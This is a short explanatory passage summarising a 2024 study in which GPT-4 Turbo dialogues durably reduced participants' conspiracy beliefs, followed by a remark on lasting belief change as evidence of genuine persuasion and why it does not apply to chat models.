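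Evidence can still change beliefs that people have held for years. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average relative to a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, and the drop was just as large two months later.

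A lasting change of mind is a good sign that a person was persuaded, because someone who agrees only to end an argument tends to go back to her own view afterward. Researchers can't use this sign with a chat model, which loses even a well-founded change when the conversation ends.
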